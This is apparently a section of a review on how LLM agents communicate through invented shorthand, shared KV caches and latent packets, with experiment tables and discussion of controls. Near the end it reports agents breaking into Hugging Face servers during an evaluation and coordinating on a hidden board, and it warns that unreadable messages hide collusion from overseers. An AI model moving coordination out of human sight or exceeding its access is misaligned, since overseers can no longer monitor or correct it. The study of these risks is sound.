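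## Invented shorthand and internal states as messages

Penalizing a sender for its messages may change how it writes as well as whether it helps. If the penalty applies to every word and the same models keep working together, they can develop a shared shorthand. If researchers connect the models directly, the sender can pass on some of the numbers it computed while reading instead of words. Both methods can save time, but they produce messages that people can't read.

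### From a sentence to five characters

In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied shorthand with a task in which two agents treat a sick alien, a cube-shaped being called a Veyru. One agent is with the patient and can observe its sounds and colours but knows nothing about its anatomy. The other is a doctor who knows the treatments but can't see the patient. They have to exchange symptoms and instructions quickly because the Veyru gets worse while they talk. The team's open-source platform, also called GlossoGen, came out of a programme run by the research funder Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) also shows agents developing a shorthand in a spot-the-difference game.

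The news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes agents that started out communicating in plain English. In one experiment, an instruction shrank over several rounds from a full sentence to "@D8fB", and the other agent still acted on it. According to the report, nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

Shorthand developed only when the agents were under pressure to be efficient, ran on the most capable current models, and had a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could agree on conventions. The postmortem probably matters because a new abbreviation is expensive to introduce in an emergency. Suppose an instruction takes 40 tokens in English and 5 in shorthand, and explaining the shorthand takes 100. The abbreviation then pays for itself only at the third use:

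100 / (40 − 5) ≈ 2.9

Explaining an abbreviation between rounds takes no time away from the patient, so even a rarely used one is worth having. The agents can also use English to agree on a code, which the players in Lewis's signalling game cannot do.

Once both sides know the code, five characters can distinguish about 7.3 billion messages (94⁵, since an ordinary keyboard has 94 printable characters). The saving for a language model is smaller than the character count suggests, because an unfamiliar string often takes a token for every character or two, while a common English word usually takes only one.

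The string was an instruction, though, and the receiving agent only had to carry it out. Partners can agree on names for treatments that recur, but a maths solver that is given each problem once may be missing a different step every time, so they can agree on much less in advance.

The method in *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) is closer to an explanation. Several agents invent compact notations for reasoning, and the method keeps the ones that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people can read them. The successful notations dropped most narrative text and kept symbols for reusable parts of an argument, such as the value of a variable, the current subgoal or a check.

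### A code for English or a new language?

If "@D8fB" stands for one English sentence, it is part of a code, and anyone with the list of abbreviations can translate it. A language also has parts with their own meanings and rules for combining them, so its users can understand messages that nobody has sent before.

| Message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K2 | Cool the second face |
| K5 | Cool the fifth face |
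| M2 | Press the second face |
| M5 | Never used before, but must mean "press the fifth face" |

With six treatments, six faces and three strengths, a list with one entry for each whole instruction would need 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 entries, while a list with one entry for each part needs only 6 + 6 + 3 = 15.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their agents' languages were compositional, meaning that parts combine in this way, and that the agents could form new words from existing pieces. Such a language is more than a list of abbreviations, but a system can have its own grammar and still express only ideas that its users learned from human text. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes its notations in these more modest terms. The models had already learned human language, mathematical notation and common abbreviations, and the selection for brevity started from those.

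If the messages were an arbitrary list, a newcomer would have to learn every entry, but it could work out M5 from three other messages and what the agents did after each one. In GlossoGen, new agents learned an existing language just from its use, including agents on weaker models that could not have invented it. A weaker model may belong to the same family as the inventors, so this result does not show whether a solver from another family could learn the language as easily. It probably could, since the messages are text, but it would need to see them in use first.

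The shorthand a model learns might also be useless elsewhere. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) traces names that agents coined in 2.6 million messages across simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names but shared few of them, and those near the agent that coined a name were the most likely to adopt it. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different conventions.

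### Sending numbers instead of words

As a language model reads, each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation, turns every token into lists of numbers. The model stores two of these lists, a key and a value, to avoid computing them again for each new word. When it writes the next word, it uses the keys to decide how relevant each earlier token is, then takes a weighted average of the values. If it gives two earlier tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 4 and −2, the result is

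0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.4

In a real model, values are long lists of numbers, and the model repeats this process at every layer. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. A solver that receives another model's cache can, in principle, continue as if it had read the text itself.

Two copies of the same model can share a cache directly, but different models can't because the numbers in a cache have meaning only within the model that produced them. A number used in one model to track who is speaking may have an unrelated role in another. Models from different families may also have different numbers of layers, divide text into different tokens and record word order differently.

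In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an adapter, a set of small networks that convert one model's cache into a form another can use. In the first phase, both models read the same text, and the adapter learned to reproduce the solver's own cache. In the second, it learned to produce caches that led the solver to write correct solutions to GSM8K, MATH algebra and ARC questions.

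In the cross-family test, Mistral-7B, one of the weak solvers in Choi and colleagues' maths experiment, was the sender and Qwen3-4B was the solver. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The adapter had trained on questions like those in the first three rows but not on those in the last three.

| Questions | Solver alone | Question and text message | Question and cache | Text message only | Cache only |
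|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4 | 72.3 | 90.4 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 79.6 | 34.6 | 54.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.2 | 78.3 | 91.3 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 65.0 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| MedQA | 47.7 | 54.2 | 62.0 | 51.8 | 41.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 74.6 | 73.0 |

When the solver could see the question, the cache beat the text message on all six benchmarks and the solver alone on five. Mistral's knowledge probably doesn't explain this. Mistral only read the question and wrote no reasoning, so its cache mostly represented the question, which the solver could already see. Yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 35 points. Much of that rise may come from the adapter's training on correct solutions, which neither the solver alone nor the text condition had. A trained cache could work like a general prompt that improves the solver's answers whatever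 the question is.

Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments supports this suspicion. They had Qwen3-4B send its cache to a copy of itself that could also see the question. When they kept only 10 randomly chosen groups of keys and values out of the cache's 288, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.7% to 88.4%. When the copy couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even when they kept 150 groups.

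The last two columns of the table are better evidence of communication because the solver could learn the question only from the message. Guessing could not produce a score of 65% on GSM8K, so the cache must have carried much of the question from one family to the other. The cache did better than the text message on the three familiar benchmarks and worse on the three new ones. But the sender could have forwarded the question as text, which would have put the solver in the same position as when it worked alone. The solver's scores when working alone are higher than the cache-only scores on five of the six benchmarks.

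### The same message for every question

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *LatComm* and measured how much of the improvement did not depend on the message's content. They gave one model a passage without the question, compressed the model's internal states into a fixed-size packet, and passed the packet to a solver that otherwise had only the question and answer options. They kept both models' weights fixed and trained the parts connecting them, first so that the solver could reproduce passages and then so that it could answer multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets.

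For the control, they averaged the packets from 2,048 passages and gave the solver this constant packet with every question, in both training and testing. This let the solver's connecting parts learn everything about the task except what a particular passage contained. The average accuracies below are for Qwen3.5-9B as the sender and Gemma-3-1B as the solver.

| What the solver received with the question | 12 familiar datasets | 3 new datasets |
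|---|---|---|
| Nothing, no training | 27.98% | 28.74% |
| The passage as text, no training | 27.73% | 28.63% |
| Constant packet, with training | 54.04% | 41.30% |
| Best rival, a single list of numbers for each passage, with training | 55.46% | 40.59% |
| LatComm packet, with training | 59.00% | 46.63% |

On the familiar datasets, the total improvement over the untrained solver splits into two parts:

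59.00 − 27.98 = (54.04 − 27.98) + (59.00 − 54.04)

31.02 = 26.06 + 4.96

About 84% of the improvement came without any information about the passage. This version of Gemma had no training in following instructions and started near chance, so it first had to learn how to choose an option. Many questions can also be answered without the passage. With the constant packet, Gemma correctly answered 82% of the science questions in SciQ.

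The best competing method beat the constant packet by only 1.4 points on the familiar datasets and did slightly worse than it on the new ones. Without the constant packet as a control, that method would appear to have doubled the solver's accuracy by conveying information about the passage. LatComm's 5-point advantage is small but more convincing, and it was about as large on the new datasets. Across six pairs of models, three of which combined different families, LatComm beat the constant packet by 3.5 to 5.6 points. Pairing models from different families therefore seems to reduce the advantage only slightly once researchers have trained the connection.

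The shuffled-message test gives a very different figure. With Qwen3.5-0.8B as the solver, accuracy was 65.4% with the right packet, 45.6% with a packet from another passage and 60.3% with the constant packet. The content appears to be worth about 20 points when measured by shuffling, but about 5 when measured against the constant packet. The estimates differ because the wrong packet misleads a solver that has learned to rely on packets, whereas the constant-packet solver has learned to manage without useful ones. Shuffling therefore tests whether the solver uses the message rather than how much it needs it, which the constant packet tests.

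The same control would help to interpret Chen and colleagues' results. If a constant cache, trained in the same way, raised Qwen3-4B to 75% on MATH-500, Mistral's reading of the question would account for less than 5 of the 35 points. The control would also help to interpret a surprising result on a task in which two agents each read a document and a third answered a question about both. Qwen3-4B answered 56% of the questions exactly right with caches from two copies of Qwen3-8B, but only 36% when it read all the documents itself. With LatComm's constant packet, which contained nothing about the passage, the small Qwen solver also scored higher than when it read the passage (60.3% versus 51.4%).

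For prose explanations, the equivalent is a fixed note of similar length attached to every problem, such as advice to define the unknowns and check the result. If researchers train the solver to use explanations, they should train another copy with the fixed note. When the solver receives only the message, as in Choi and colleagues' experiment, a fixed note would give it no problem to solve, so a message that only restates the problem is a better comparison.

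### Speed, capacity and who can read the message

LatComm saves the most time when a solver has to answer many questions about one long text. On a set of articles with about 18 questions each, Qwen3.5-0.8B took 511 milliseconds per question when it read the whole article and 131 milliseconds when it used a packet. Including the 0.71 seconds needed to prepare the packet, the total time per article fell from 9.26 seconds to 3.09. The packet is slower for a single question, so it would save no time in an exchange where each message concerns one problem.

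Chen and colleagues' method can save computation even on a single question because the sender doesn't have to write anything and the solver doesn't have to read a long reply. They estimated that the Mistral–Qwen pair needed about half as much computation as with text, but the estimate leaves out running the adapter and moving the data. In their Qwen experiments, a cache was about 27 to 30 megabytes and a text message 3 to 4 kilobytes. Over a 100-megabit connection, the cache would take more than two seconds to send and the text less than a millisecond.

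Greater capacity could preserve details that a written summary leaves out. But LatComm's small Qwen solver scored 65.1% on new datasets when it received the passages as text and 49.8% when it received packets. The full text is a much harder baseline for these methods to beat than the short hints that made little difference in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

A new solver can also use prose immediately. Both internal-state methods need separate training for each pair of sender and solver, so ten models all communicating with one another would need 10 × 9 = 90 trained connections. These methods also need access to the models' internal numbers, which rules out models available only through a text interface. Shorthand needs no such access, and a new agent can learn it by watching, but until then the agent understands the messages no better than a person would.

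Schmidt Sciences warns that unreadable messages make it harder to detect collusion or cheating, trace how a group of agents reached an answer, or have a person take over from an agent. It has already seen a version of this problem outside controlled language experiments. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and developed shorthand on a hidden message board.

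People may be able to decode some shorthand by comparing messages with what the agents did next. A cache is much harder to inspect, so it is also harder to tell whether the sender has helped the solver or given it the answer. A researcher can read prose and look for the answer or for a step that makes the answer trivial to find. To check a cache, the researcher would have to train another program to extract the answer, and if that program failed, the solver might still be able to find the answer.
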